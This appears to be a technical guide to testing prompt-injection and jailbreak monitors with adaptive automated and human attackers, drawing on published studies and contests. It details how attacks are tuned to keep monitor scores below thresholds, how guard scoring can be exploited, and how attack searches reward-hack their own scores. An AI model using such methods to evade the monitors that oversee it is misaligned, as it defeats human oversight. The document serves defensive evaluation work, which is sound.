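The attacker's copy of the monitor has to match more than the weights, because the same filter can behave quite differently when an operator applies it to single sentences rather than whole documents. If the monitor reads the model's answer, the attack also depends partly on chance, since the model may word its answer differently next time. That variation doesn't protect a monitor that screens incoming email, because the attacker wrote the text it reads.

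An attacker without access to a monitor's weights can sometimes practise on a substitute. Aremu and colleagues tested a probe on a model's activations, with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless cases. An attack that wasn't designed to evade the probe got 75% of harmful answers past it. When the attacker trained a separate probe and tuned the attack against that, the figure rose to 93%. The two probes presumably detected much the same pattern in the activations, which is why Aremu and colleagues propose a monitor with a secret key. They make no claim about attackers who can query the deployed monitor.

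### Feedback

A confidence score is the most useful feedback short of gradients. It shows the attacker which rejected attempts came closer to passing, so they can improve the attack before any attempt succeeds. A flag gives only a yes or no. The model's final output shows whether it followed the attacker's instructions, but may not show whether a silent monitor raised a flag.

An attacker who sees only which injections succeed can't tell whether the monitor caught a failed one or the model ignored it. Ma and colleagues chose this setting because someone who redirects payments to their own account can count the payments that arrive, but not the attempts that failed. That count gives the attacker a rough score, but only if some injections succeed. The team left out one group of AgentDojo tasks because the agents completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in 52.9% of cases, which would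 have given the attacker very little to learn from.

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), a public contest run mainly by Microsoft researchers, gave attackers an intermediate level of feedback. Participants planted prompt injections in emails for a simulated email assistant to process. After each try, they learned which objectives they had met, such as getting past the defence or triggering the assistant's email tool, but they couldn't read the assistant's reply.

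An evaluator should find out what the real product returns. If a commercial filter gives its customers a confidence score, an attacker can get one by becoming a customer. Shi and colleagues also treat an attacker with access to output probabilities as realistic, because attackers can often approximate those probabilities indirectly.

An attacker without gradients can still follow much the same strategy as one who has them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes how such an attacker could try random changes and keep the best. This search would be less efficient, so the evaluator has to consider the attacker's feedback and budget together.

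More feedback doesn't guarantee a better attack. Ma and colleagues' attacker did slightly worse when it could see the filter's scores. An evaluator who grants extra feedback should also keep the results of the simpler attack and count a case as broken if either attack succeeds. Otherwise the monitor may look more robust against the more powerful attacker than against the simpler one.

### Control

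An evaluator testing injections has to specify how much of the agent's input the attacker can write. Ma and colleagues let their attacker insert text into a document such as a hotel review or a bill, but not change the rest, because heavy editing might arouse suspicion. In Abdelnabi and colleagues' contest, participants wrote the subject and body of an email. Some levels showed the assistant this email automatically. In others, the assistant had to find it by searching the mailbox, and participants used the subject line to make that more likely.

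A test that always shows the agent the injection overstates the attacker's success on a system that searches, because a real search might not return the injection. The test is still reasonable for evaluating the monitor alone.

Most threat models for injection treat the user's own message as trustworthy. Narisetty and colleagues point out that this assumption fails if an attacker can trick the user into pasting hostile text into the conversation. If a monitor has been tested only on incoming documents, its operator shouldn't claim that it covers this case.

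The limits apply to the tester as well. Athalye and colleagues attacked each image defence within the limits its developers had assumed when they claimed it was secure, because an attack outside those limits would not have refuted the claim. Unrealistic limits would be grounds for a separate criticism.

### Budget

The number of tries an attacker gets can greatly change the result. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for injections against Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, which succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. With an independent 4.7% chance on each try, a hundred tries would have succeeded about 99% of the time. Some cases must be much harder than others, so an evaluator has to run the hundred tries instead of calculating the result from the one-try rate.

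Abdelnabi and colleagues counted how many submissions each successful team made before its first success. The average was 89 against a text classifier, 159 against a probe on activations and 506 against a prompted language model. A limit of 100 tries would therefore have missed many of the successful attacks on the prompted model. But these averages are a poor basis for setting a limit. The standard deviation for the prompted model was 948, nearly twice the average, so a few very persistent teams must have raised the average while others succeeded much sooner. The averages also leave out teams that never succeeded.

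Tries on the attacker's own copy of the monitor should have a separate budget from tries on the live service. Tries on the copy use only computing time, and the provider can't count them, slow them down or ban anyone for them. A limit of 20 live tries does little to restrict an attacker who has already tested 10,000 candidates on an identical monitor.

For jailbreaks, time may be a better measure of the attacker's budget than the number of queries. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose recording how many harmful requests each tester gets answered over time. They set the budget by describing the attacker of concern, a novice with less than $30,000, and say that testers should have at least that attacker's resources.

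Enforcing account bans during the test would waste testers' time and make the results erratic, so their method lets testers keep their accounts. The developer tells testers when they would have been banned and adds time to their score. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account. If a tester needs 20 hours and would have been banned six times, and a new account takes three hours to get, the adjusted time is 38 hours.

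Banning accounts makes less sense against prompt injections, because the hostile text appears in the victim's account and a ban would punish the wrong person. The operator can block the sender, but the evaluator then has to estimate how quickly the attacker could find another address.

### The worst case or a realistic case

Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker wide access and a large computing budget, while Ma and colleagues allowed theirs only a few rounds and a count of successes. Ma and colleagues say the earlier results from Nasr and colleagues show what can be broken in principle, and describe their own as a more practical assessment.

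Developers who test a monitor against a powerful attacker don't have to predict who will attack. If the monitor withstands the attack, the result is also evidence about every weaker attacker, including next year's, who may have better tools. Developers who instead test against a guess at today's typical attacker have to keep revising that guess.

Critics reply that such attackers may not exist. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns systems that detect intruders on computer networks, cites earlier work that found no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a system. Outsiders don't have the model's gradients. On this view, operators are paying for expensive defences against attacks that only researchers carry out.

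The lack of evidence is weaker support than it looks, since an operator may never notice a successful evasion or learn how the attacker found it. The point about cost is stronger, because a company with a limited budget should probably stop the crude attacks it receives every day before it worries about an attacker who has its model weights.

Ma and colleagues' stronger argument is that Nasr and colleagues relied partly on human experts for their results, which makes the attacks hard to repeat or run at scale. A low-budget automated attack can be run again after every change to the monitor, and different teams can compare their results. It is also hard for a vendor to dismiss an attack that succeeds under such tight limits.

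The two approaches test different claims, and a developer makes a mistake by using the realistic test to support the worst-case claim. A weak attacker's failure shows little about what a strong one could do. But if a weak attacker succeeds, a strong one can too, so the evaluator can stop there and report a serious weakness.

### A threat model for an email monitor

Suppose a company has an agent that summarises employees' email and can send replies. A monitor scores each incoming email and withholds it from the agent if the score is above a threshold. The attacker wants the agent to send a confidential sales figure to an outside address. The evaluator could write the threat model in these two ways.

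| Choice | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | That the company uses an email agent, probably with some filter | The monitor's weights and threshold and the agent's instructions, but not the victim's mail or exact request |
| Feedback | Whether the figure arrives | The monitor's score and flag, and everything the agent writes or does, during practice |
| Control | Subject and body of one email at a time | Subject, body and attachments of several emails that the agent may read together |
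| Budget | 20 emails per mailbox from one address, which the company blocks after three flags | 10,000 tries on a copy and two weeks of an expert's time, then 20 emails per mailbox with no blocking |

In both versions, the evaluator runs the final attack on 200 test mailboxes that the attacker has never seen.

Suppose the weak attacker extracts the figure from two mailboxes. The company can then claim that an outsider who knows nothing about the filter and sends up to 20 emails from one address rarely succeeds. It can't claim that the monitor catches 99% of injections, because the agent may have ignored many that the monitor missed. To make a claim about the monitor, the evaluator would have to record which emails the monitor flagged and run the same attack with it off.

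If the weak attacker succeeds on 60 mailboxes, the company already has its answer and can save the cost of the strong test.

If the strong attacker succeeds on only two mailboxes, the company can make a much broader claim, covering former employees who know the system and outsiders who obtain a copy of the monitor. That claim still depends on the expert having built a good attack. If the attacker succeeds on 150 mailboxes, the company has to drop any claim that the monitor withstands informed attackers. It may still keep the monitor based on the weak test, if it says so and protects the sales figure in some other way.

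### When the tested attacker is weaker than the real one

The weak version would be the wrong test if the company's monitor were a public model, because any attacker could download it and practise against it. A vendor might still run that test, find that 1% of attempts succeed and advertise a filter that "blocks 99% of attacks". A customer who expects 10,000 hostile emails might then plan for 100 to get through. But an attacker who has found an email that passes will send that one instead of the kinds that fail.

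Researchers can unintentionally understate an attacker in this way. Aremu and colleagues tested two public guard models, LlamaGuard and Qwen3Guard, by tuning attacks against a smaller version of Qwen3Guard. These attacks got 85% of harmful answers past LlamaGuard and 79% past the larger Qwen3Guard. Without tuning, the same attack got 90% and 88% past them, so tuning against the smaller model seems to have weakened it. A real attacker could have downloaded the exact models, and by the researchers' own reasoning, every evasion found that way would have carried over. The 85% and 79% therefore underestimate what an informed attacker could achieve.

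Ma and colleagues made a similar compromise to save money. Two of the defences they tested use a language model to decide what the agent may do. They tuned their attacks against versions of these defences that used a cheaper model, then measured success against versions that used GPT-4o. They describe the success rates as a lower bound on what an attacker who practised on the GPT-4o versions would achieve.

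Narisetty and colleagues show how to word a claim that rests on a weak attack. They tested Progent, a defence that restricts an agent's tool calls, on a small open model. Progent cut the average success rate of the fixed attack from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack they wrote by hand with the defence in mind reached only 2.6%. They wrote that the result is "consistent with" such defences being harder to beat but does not establish it, because they had tried a single template on a weak model and no optimised attack.

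## Building an automated attack and checking that it is strong enough

Narisetty and colleagues could conclude little from their hand-written template because it tested only one idea. An automated attack can test hundreds, using each result to choose what to try next. Nasr and colleagues describe most such attacks as a loop of four steps: propose candidate texts, score them by running them on the defended system, select the most promising, and update the method that generates the next candidates. For the email monitor in the earlier example, each candidate would be a hostile email, scored on how close the agent came to sending out the sales figure and how suspicious the monitor rated the email.

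Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence isn't robust if any adaptive version of this loop beats it. If the loop fails, the defence may be strong or the attack may be badly built, and the evaluator has to find out which.

### Three ways to run the loop

A gradient search changes the text directly, usually one token at a time. It uses the model's gradient to estimate which replacement tokens would make the attacker's desired output more likely, tries some of them, keeps the best and repeats. The best-known method, GCG, uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to tune a 20-token suffix.

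Gradient search requires access to the model's weights, and even then it is unreliable. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, but text can only change by whole tokens, and a small change in wording can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably. Nasr and colleagues used GCG on only one of their twelve defences and generally recommend attacks that work with ordinary text. A failed gradient search is therefore much weaker evidence of robustness for a language-model monitor than for an image classifier. The evaluator should at least record what quantity the search minimised, how many tokens it could change, and how many steps and restarts it had.

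Reinforcement learning can train a language model to write attacks. In Nasr and colleagues' version, the attacker model submits a candidate attack, receives the defended system's reply and a score, and revises the candidate. Each session has five such rounds, and its result is the best of the five scores. The attacker runs 32 independent sessions for each sample, and training adjusts the attacker's weights to make the tactics from the better sessions more likely.

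Nasr and colleagues started from a model with no safety training, which presumably made it more likely to write attacks. They also gave it the methodology section of the paper that described each defence. Thirty-two sessions of five rounds come to 160 tries per sample, but training may reuse a sample, so an evaluator should log the number of weight updates as well as the rounds and sessions. The log should also include the starting model and everything it was given to read.

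A search guided by a language model improves the examples the attacker sees without changing the attacker's weights. At each step, Nasr and colleagues showed Gemini-2.5 Pro a selection of past attempts with their scores and asked for better ones. They sampled eight candidates per step and allowed up to 800 queries per scenario, or about 100 steps. The program stored past attempts in a grid, sorted by length and by how much they differed from one another, and kept only the best attempt in each cell. This stopped one early success from displacing every other approach.

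They tried two versions of this search and don't believe the choice of algorithm matters much. Scoring the attempts was harder. A score that records only success or failure doesn't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt, so the search becomes guesswork. The probability that the model assigns to a particular output, a common score in other attacks, was not useful either. Instead, they had a second language model read what the agent had done and give the attacker model a rating of the attempt from 1 to 10, along with written feedback.

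Whichever form the attack takes, the evaluator should keep every attempt and its scores, including the failures, because the successes alone can't show whether the attack was improving.

### Scoring the model and the monitor together

The attacker has to get the model to act and keep the monitor quiet with the same text. If x is the attacker's text, the aim is to maximise

Pr[A(x) = 1 and S(x) < τ]

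where A(x) is 1 if the model does what the attacker wants and 0 otherwise, S(x) is the monitor's score and τ is its threshold. This is a probability because the model may respond differently each time. If the monitor reads the model's response, S(x) varies too.

The loop can't use this formula directly, since the probability is close to zero for nearly every early candidate. It needs a score that rewards partial progress, such as

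J(x) = g(x) − λ · max(0, S(x) − τ)

where g(x) grades progress towards the attacker's goal and λ sets the penalty for exceeding the threshold. Once the monitor's score falls below the threshold, the penalty disappears and the search can concentrate on the goal. An evaluator may want to aim slightly below τ, so that a small random change in the score doesn't cause a flag.

A simpler approach is to average the two scores. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026) did this in *AgentWatcher* when testing their own prompt-injection monitor. AgentWatcher picks out the passages that most influenced an agent's action, then has a small language model decide whether they contain an injection, following written rules. One score from 1 to 10 measured how well the injection worked on the main model, and another measured how well it evaded the monitor. The attack tried to raise their average.

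Averaging can hide the most promising candidates. Suppose a search has produced these three:

| Candidate | Effect on the model | Evasion of the monitor | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant attack | 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 1 |
| Harmless text | 1 | 10 | 5.5 | 1 |
| Partly disguised attack | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The average ranks the partly disguised attack last, even though it is the only one that makes progress on both evading the monitor and achieving the attacker's goal. A search that keeps the attacks with the highest averages could use its budget on emails that the monitor always catches and emails that do nothing. Ranking attacks by the lower of their two scores would put the partly disguised one first.

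Averaging may not have weakened the test of AgentWatcher. A perfect attack scores highest whether the two scores are averaged or only the lower one counts, and the attacker model also read the replies of both the main model and the monitor, so it had evidence of what was going wrong. Nasr and colleagues beat Data Sentinel with a weighted sum. They added a measure of how unlikely the main model was to produce the attacker's output to 1.5 times a measure of how unlikely the detector was to repeat its secret key. Both measures can grow without limit, so a complete failure on either one would dominate the sum, which can't happen with scores capped at 10. Rerunning the AgentWatcher attack with the lower of the two scores would show whether averaging mattered.

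An attack search can also favor evading the monitor over completing the task when it doesn't explicitly average the two, as when Ma and colleagues' attacker wrote injections that passed the filter but did nothing. An evaluator can detect this by running each candidate with the monitor on and off, then counting how many pass and work, pass but do nothing, get flagged but would have worked, and get flagged and would not have worked. If the number that pass but do nothing keeps growing, the search is giving too much weight to evasion.

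### When the attack games its own score

Any score the loop can use is a stand-in for real success, so the attacker may find a way to raise the score without succeeding. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Nasr and colleagues found that an attacker could exploit their score when they attacked StruQ. The score measured how likely the model was to print a target phrase, and in one set-up the attacker could choose the phrase as well as the text around it. It soon learned to pick a meaningless string and repeat it many times. Language models tend to continue a repeated pattern, so the score was excellent, but the result did not show whether StruQ could resist a planted instruction.

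This kind of error can make a defence look weaker or stronger than it is. An evaluator who counts high scores as successes will underestimate the defence. One who checks the final results properly may find few real successes and conclude that the defence is strong, when the search was wasted on attacks that scored well without succeeding.

The usual remedy is to make the score match the real goal as closely as possible and to use a separate test for final success. In the email example, the score could come from a language model's rating, but the final test should check whether the sales figure reached the outside address. A second grader of the same type is not enough, because automated graders make mistakes. Nasr and colleagues also checked their successful attacks by hand for exploits of the scoring system. It also helps to read a sample of candidates during the run, because a sudden jump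 in the score may come from either a real weakness or a loophole.

### Signs that an attack is too weak

An attack that fails with no monitor installed can't show that a monitor works. For example, *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2026) tests a guard of the same name, which has a language model grade each request for harm before the main model sees it. The test used 2,215 jailbreak prompts from six attack methods, but only about three of them worked on the recent open model Qwen3.5-9B with no guard.

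Adding SelfGrader reduced the ASR from 0.11% to zero. The ASR was not very informative here, because a simple filter that let 94% of the prompts through also had an ASR of 0.11%. Zhang and colleagues recognised the problem and compared the guards by the share of prompts that got past them, which was zero for SelfGrader. That share is a fair measure of how well SelfGrader recognises these prompts, but nearly all of them were harmless to the model, and a prompt that could persuade the model might look quite different.

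The same methods worked much better on an older model, Vicuna-13B, with an average ASR of 54.9%. SelfGrader reduced this to 7.5%, but it let through 55% of one group of prompts, which were ordinary jailbreaks that people had shared online, and 25% of that group succeeded. The attacks' strength may not be the only reason SelfGrader did worse on Vicuna. It normally uses the protected model as the grader, and with Vicuna it had to use a coarser scale.

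An evaluator should therefore report the attack's success on the undefended model under the same budget. Nasr and colleagues' search passes this check on all four of their models. If a model resists every attack the evaluator can build, putting the same monitor in front of a more compliant model tests the monitor better.

The attack's success rate should also rise with the number of tries until it succeeds in most cases. If the rate stays near zero, the attack may not be learning, although the attack on Data Sentinel also seemed to be failing before it suddenly improved. Most of Nasr and colleagues' searches stopped improving well before 800 queries, but they ran each search only once and report large differences between runs, so a fresh start might have succeeded where a long run got stuck. Evaluators should spend part of the budget on restarts before treating a plateau as the monitor's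 limit.

An attacker with the same number of tries but no memory of earlier ones is a useful baseline for the loop. If the two attackers do equally well, the feedback isn't helping. Jain and colleagues ran this comparison, and their attacker without memory never succeeded.

More access shouldn't make an attacker less successful, because the attacker can always ignore the extra information. Nasr and colleagues' attack on MELON fit this expectation, succeeding more often once the attacker knew MELON's design. Athalye and colleagues applied a similar check to attacks on image classifiers, treating it as a warning sign when an attack that used gradients did worse than one that didn't. If knowledge of the monitor makes no difference, the monitor may be robust, but the evaluator should first confirm that the attack is using that knowledge.

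### One technique counted thousands of times

A large number of successful attacks can also be misleading. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* reports on a study from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. The researchers ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks with 7,132 working attacks, and RL-Hammer broke 33.39% with 4,282.

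These percentages correspond to about 385 and 187 tasks. The tools averaged roughly 19 and 23 working attacks for each task they broke, so most of their successful attacks were on tasks they had already broken.

The researchers then retrained one copy of the model on each tool's attacks and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen. The copy trained on PISmith's larger set did worse. The most successful attack hijacked it in 47.5% of cases, compared with 27.5% for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's set.

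The difference is 19 of the 40 tasks against 11, and chance alone could come close to producing it. But the larger set of attacks produced the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups the researchers tried, which makes chance a less likely explanation. They chose those 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them, so the rates are higher than they would be on ordinary tasks.

The researchers attribute the result at least partly to repetition. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already complete, it tends to use it everywhere. Both tools had checks meant to encourage variety, but the checks compared wording rather than technique. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it satisfied its check by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text, another case of reward hacking. By the researchers' measure, both collections stopped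 gaining much variety early in training.

The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attacker an extra reward for finding a new technique. It also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Attackers who rewrote their injections over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks on the three models tested this way. The researchers have not compared the automated sorting with human judgement, and they don't claim that repetition explains the whole difference between the two tools.

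A technique that works thousands of times proves that the monitor has a weakness. But if the developer fixes that weakness, runs the same tool again and sees almost no successes, they may wrongly conclude that the monitor is robust. Evaluators should group the successes by technique and report how many distinct techniques the tool found. They can also forbid the most common technique and restart the search. If the success rate collapses, the tool had found only one effective technique, and the monitor may have other weaknesses that the tool never searched for.

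### Three defence papers with adaptive tests

Developers now often report adaptive tests of their own defences, but they use "adaptive" to describe very different attacks. AgentWatcher, SelfGrader and GuardrailAgent all come with tests described as adaptive. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) presents a jailbreak detector that compares requests and replies with a growing collection of known jailbreaks and summaries of attack methods. The table shows what the attacker could do in each test.

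| Defence and test | What the attacker could change | What the attacker could observe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentWatcher, automated search | The injected text | The replies of both the model and the monitor | ASR of 6% to 8%, against 55% to 60% with no defence |
| AgentWatcher, hand-written | Nothing after choosing one of four additions | Nothing | ASR of 3% to 9%, against 21% to 28% with no defence |
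| SelfGrader, three jailbreak searches | The request or conversation | The model's replies and possibly the guard's decisions | ASR of 0% to 6%, against 14% to 91% with no defence |
| SelfGrader, suffix search | A suffix added to known jailbreaks | How likely the guard was to produce one chosen token | ASR of 0% |
| GuardrailAgent, fixed suffixes | Nothing after choosing one of five suffixes | Nothing | 86% to 93% of attacks detected |
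| GuardrailAgent, paraphrasing | Individual words, for up to 20 rounds | The similarity score from one part of the detector | ASR of 1.4%, against 4.9% for the original prompts |

The automated search in AgentWatcher comes closest to a proper adaptive attack. Wang and colleagues adapted two existing methods, PAIR and TAP, in which an attacker model rewrites its attempts after seeing their scores. The attacker also saw the monitor's full reply, including its reasons for flagging the text. The attacks clearly worked on the undefended model, but the AgentWatcher monitor stopped most of them.

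The test still supports a narrower claim than the paper's main results do. AgentWatcher is meant to protect agents, and fixed attacks on agent benchmarks succeeded against it at most 4% of the time. The adaptive attacks ran only on a code-completion dataset, and the paper doesn't give their query budget. None of the attacks was designed to target the step that chooses which passages the monitor reads. If that step overlooked an injection, the monitor would miss it however good its rules were.

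The time each check takes may help explain the limited test. AgentWatcher needs about 8.2 seconds per check on one high-end graphics processor. A search of 800 queries would take nearly two hours for a single case, not counting the time the attacker needs to write its candidates. A slow monitor takes a long time to test properly, so its developers may stop sooner than an attacker would.

The hand-written attacks are less informative. Wang and colleagues added messages addressed to the monitor, such as a false definition of prompt injection, but didn't adapt them in response to its replies. The messages also seem to have made the injections less effective. Injections with these messages succeeded 21% to 28% of the time on the undefended model, compared with 32% and 50% for two ordinary fixed attacks on the same dataset.

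The strongest evidence for SelfGrader comes from X-Teaming, an attack that searches for a whole conversation that will lead a model into harmful answers. The attack succeeded 91% of the time against the undefended Llama-3-8B and never with SelfGrader in place. How adaptive this test was depends on what the attacker learned from the guard, since an attacker who sees only a standard refusal can't tell how close it came to getting through. Zhang and colleagues say in one place that the attacks used feedback from both the target model and the guard, but their detailed description mentions only the target model.

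The suffix search has a more basic problem, which becomes clear from the way SelfGrader calculates its score. It asks the grader how harmful a request is and, separately, how harmless it is, both on a scale from 0 to 100. It then combines the two grades as

score = ½h + ½(100 − b)

where h is the grade for harm and b is the grade for harmlessness. SelfGrader blocks requests that score above 50.

The search looked for a suffix that would make the grader output 0. That is the best answer for an attacker on the question about harm, but on the question about harmlessness it means the request is extremely dangerous. A suffix that produced 0 both times would give a combined score of 50, which is the threshold. An informed attacker would have searched for the lowest combined score, which requires a 0 for harm and a 100 for harmlessness.

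The results also suggest that the attack was weak. The suffix helped little or not at all against two other guards: Llama Guard let through 47% of prompts with the suffix and 56% without it, and SelfDefend let through 29% with it and 26% without it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the suffix added little, and suggest that the long instructions surrounding each request diluted its effect on SelfGrader. An attacker who knew those instructions could include them in the search, so this explanation points to a weakness in the attack as much as a strength in the guard.

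GuardrailAgent's suffix test is effectively static. Chang and colleagues added five known types of prompt injection to existing jailbreaks to try to make the detector answer that it was uncertain. They report that this did not work reliably, but detection fell from 93.1% with the simplest suffix to 85.9% with a combination of techniques, so the share of missed attacks roughly doubled. They attribute the drop to suffixes that distorted the original request. The figures cover only detection, so they don't show how many of the missed prompts still worked on the model.

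Their paraphrasing test does have a loop, in which a language model replaced words with synonyms until the request no longer closely resembled any jailbreak in the detector's collection. Of 1,440 prompts, 232 got past this comparison, 48 of those got past the rest of the input check, and 20 worked on the target model. Reporting how many prompts got through each stage is good practice because it shows where the attack failed.

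The paraphrasing attack failed mainly because its loop received a score from only one part of the detector and stopped as soon as it had beaten that part, whether or not the request still worked. The original prompts had succeeded about 71 times out of 1,440 (4.9%), and paraphrasing cut this to 20 (1.4%). A real attacker would keep the original prompt wherever it worked better, so the 1.4% can't serve as an estimate of the risk from an adaptive attacker.

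A better test would start from the prompts that GuardrailAgent already misses. It missed about a quarter of the prompts that PAIR had produced for one target model, even though PAIR had not been tuned against the detector. The new search would score each revision on both the detector's final decision and the target model's answer. Chang and colleagues put the cost of a check at $0.006 to $0.009, so 800 queries would cost about $5 to $7 per case, plus the cost of running the attacker and the target model.

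## Testing with human attackers

A person can run the same attack loop by hand. Security testers call this red-teaming when the system's owner has agreed to it.

Simple programs beat people at attacking image classifiers, because nobody can adjust thousands of pixels well by hand. But Nasr and colleagues point out that experts still found working attacks on language models where automated attacks had failed, so the team ran a public competition alongside its own automated tests. More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges. Each challenge paired a user's task for an AgentDojo agent with a harmful task, and competitors had to write planted text that would make the agent do the harmful one.

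### Whom to recruit

In a public competition, a few of the many participants find most of the important attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) describes a contest run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people attacked 13 models across 41 scenarios. One participant wrote a family of 63 nearly identical injections that worked in 21 of the scenarios and against nine of the models. Some of those models would probably have looked safer if that person hadn't entered, and the results of a test with twenty recruits depend even more on who takes part.

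Qualifications are a poor guide to who will be good at red teaming. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the top performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. But attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, and Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it.

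An organization can use public contests to find good attackers and then hire them for private work. Gray Swan invites its top performers to join real testing projects, and it runs private contests in which vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements. A private test makes more sense than a public one when testers need secret details of the monitor.

Nasr and colleagues also advise academic developers to spend some time attacking their own defence by hand, since they are often in the best position to find its weaknesses. However, developers have an interest in not finding any, so their failure to break the defence is weak evidence that it is secure.

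### What to tell them

Nasr and colleagues didn't tell competitors that some challenges might include a defence, and replaced the models' names with pseudonyms. Competitors could adapt to what the agent did, but couldn't study the defence and plan around it. Their failure to beat a defence is therefore only weak evidence that it works, although their successes are strong evidence against it.

The team advises AI companies to give human attackers details of every defence in the system, as in the strong version of the email test described earlier.

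A better reason to hide the models' names is to spread participants' effort across the models. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participant a different set of random pseudonyms and listed the models alphabetically by pseudonym, so the default model varied from person to person. This helped, and most of the models had between 130 and 160 attackers each. An organiser could do the same with several versions of a monitor, as long as the participants know how all of them work.

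Experts who work directly with a developer can get much more help than a contest could offer. OpenAI says it met roughly weekly with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, around the releases of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in 2025. OpenAI built special test configurations in response to the institute's results, and the institute sent it more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

### What feedback to give

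The competitors in Nasr and colleagues' study could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as they happened, so they could often see why an attempt had failed. An outsider who plants text in someone else's email would see far less, so an organiser who wants to draw conclusions about outsiders should hide the reasoning and tool calls from competitors.

After each submission, an automatic check told the competitor whether the attack had worked. The check sometimes made mistakes, so competitors could appeal to human judges. Appeals are a good way to find successes that the check missed. But competitors have no reason to appeal when the check wrongly counts their attack as a success, so the organiser has to look for those errors.

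### What to reward

A successful injection earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens. The shortest successful injection on each challenge also earned $200, which other competitors could take by finding a shorter one. The seven highest scorers shared another $14,600, including $8,000 for the winner.

These rules encouraged people to keep working on challenges they had already beaten, but mostly by shortening their injections. A short hostile email isn't necessarily more dangerous than a long one, and a long one may look more natural. Trimming a successful injection also tends to produce many versions of the same trick. Paying for each new technique, and paying most for cases nobody has broken, would be a better way to find out how many different weaknesses a monitor has.

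The conditions for a prize should match what a real attacker wants. In most of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios, the injection had to make the agent do something harmful and also leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. A user who noticed the attack might be able to undo the damage.

Prize size probably affects how long people persist. Nasr and colleagues offered $20,000, or less than $40 per participant, which gave few people a financial reason to spend days on a hard challenge. Dziemian and colleagues' contest offered $40,000, and Kahn reports that Gray Swan offered $300,000 in a contest that began in October 2026.

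Contests also need to be repeated because developers change their models and attackers find new techniques. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists six rounds of Gray Swan's prompt-injection contest between late 2025 and August 2026.

### How to record effort

The success rate depends heavily on what the organiser counts as an attempt. Dziemian and colleagues let participants try an injection, see the agent's response and then decide whether to submit it for judging. After removing duplicates, the researchers counted 271,588 tries, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes, so the success rate was 3.2% per try and 12.8% per submission.

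The organiser should record both, along with who made each try, when, and how long they worked. Without a record for each person, nobody can distinguish a hundred people who gave up quickly from one person who tried a hundred times.

### Success per submission

For each of five defences, Nasr and colleagues chose one pair of user task and harmful task, ran it with and without the defence, and calculated the percentage of submissions that succeeded. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with all five defences, and the table shows its results with step-by-step reasoning ("thinking") off and on. The last column covers all six models or settings tested with each defence.

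| Defence | Thinking off: without → with defence | Thinking on: without → with defence | Cases where the rate was higher with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELON | 2.7 → 0.3 | 5.0 → 2.1 | 1 of 6 |
| PromptGuard | 9.3 → 23.8 | 4.7 → 7.8 | 5 of 6 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 4.4 → 3.0 | 5.3 → 12.0 | 3 of 6 |
| Spotlighting | 28.8 → 43.7 | 10.7 → 21.4 | 4 of 6 |
| Protect AI | 2.9 → 4.8 | 12.8 → 32.5 | 4 of 6 |

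The success rate was below 5% with the defence in 18 of the 30 cases, but in 17 of the 30 it was higher with the defence than without it.

PromptGuard is a filter that can only block text, so it is very unlikely to have made Gemini 2.5 Flash two and a half times as easy to hijack. The two challenges more likely drew different people, or the same people at different stages of learning. A competitor who had beaten the undefended agent could have pasted the same text into the defended challenge. Someone who kept submitting shorter versions of a successful injection could also have added many successes to the total. Nasr and colleagues don't say whether either happened, but they warn that most submissions may have come from inexperienced people or from people who submitted repeatedly, perhaps with a script.

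These rates therefore can't show whether a defence helped. To test this, the organiser could randomly assign each participant to the defended or the undefended agent, then compare how many people in each group succeeded within the same number of tries.

A low success rate also doesn't mean that the system is safe. With MELON protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.0% of submissions succeeded with thinking off and 0.4% with it on. But the automated search, which covered a wider range of tasks, beat MELON on the same model in 89% of cases. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, only 0.5% of tries succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, but participants still broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% of tries succeeded, and participants broke it in all 37 scenarios.

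Results also depend on how success is defined. Nasr and colleagues write that competitors beat every challenge, but they report a 0.0% success rate for three of the defended cases, including both settings of GPT-5 with Protect AI's detector. This may be due to rounding, or it may be because the contest required the agent to complete the user's task as well as the harmful one, while the paper's main results required only the harmful one.

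### People compared with the search

Nasr and colleagues used 29 scenarios in both the competition and the automated search. Together, the competitors beat all 29, while the search beat 20 (69%). Only three people attempted every scenario. The best of them beat 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

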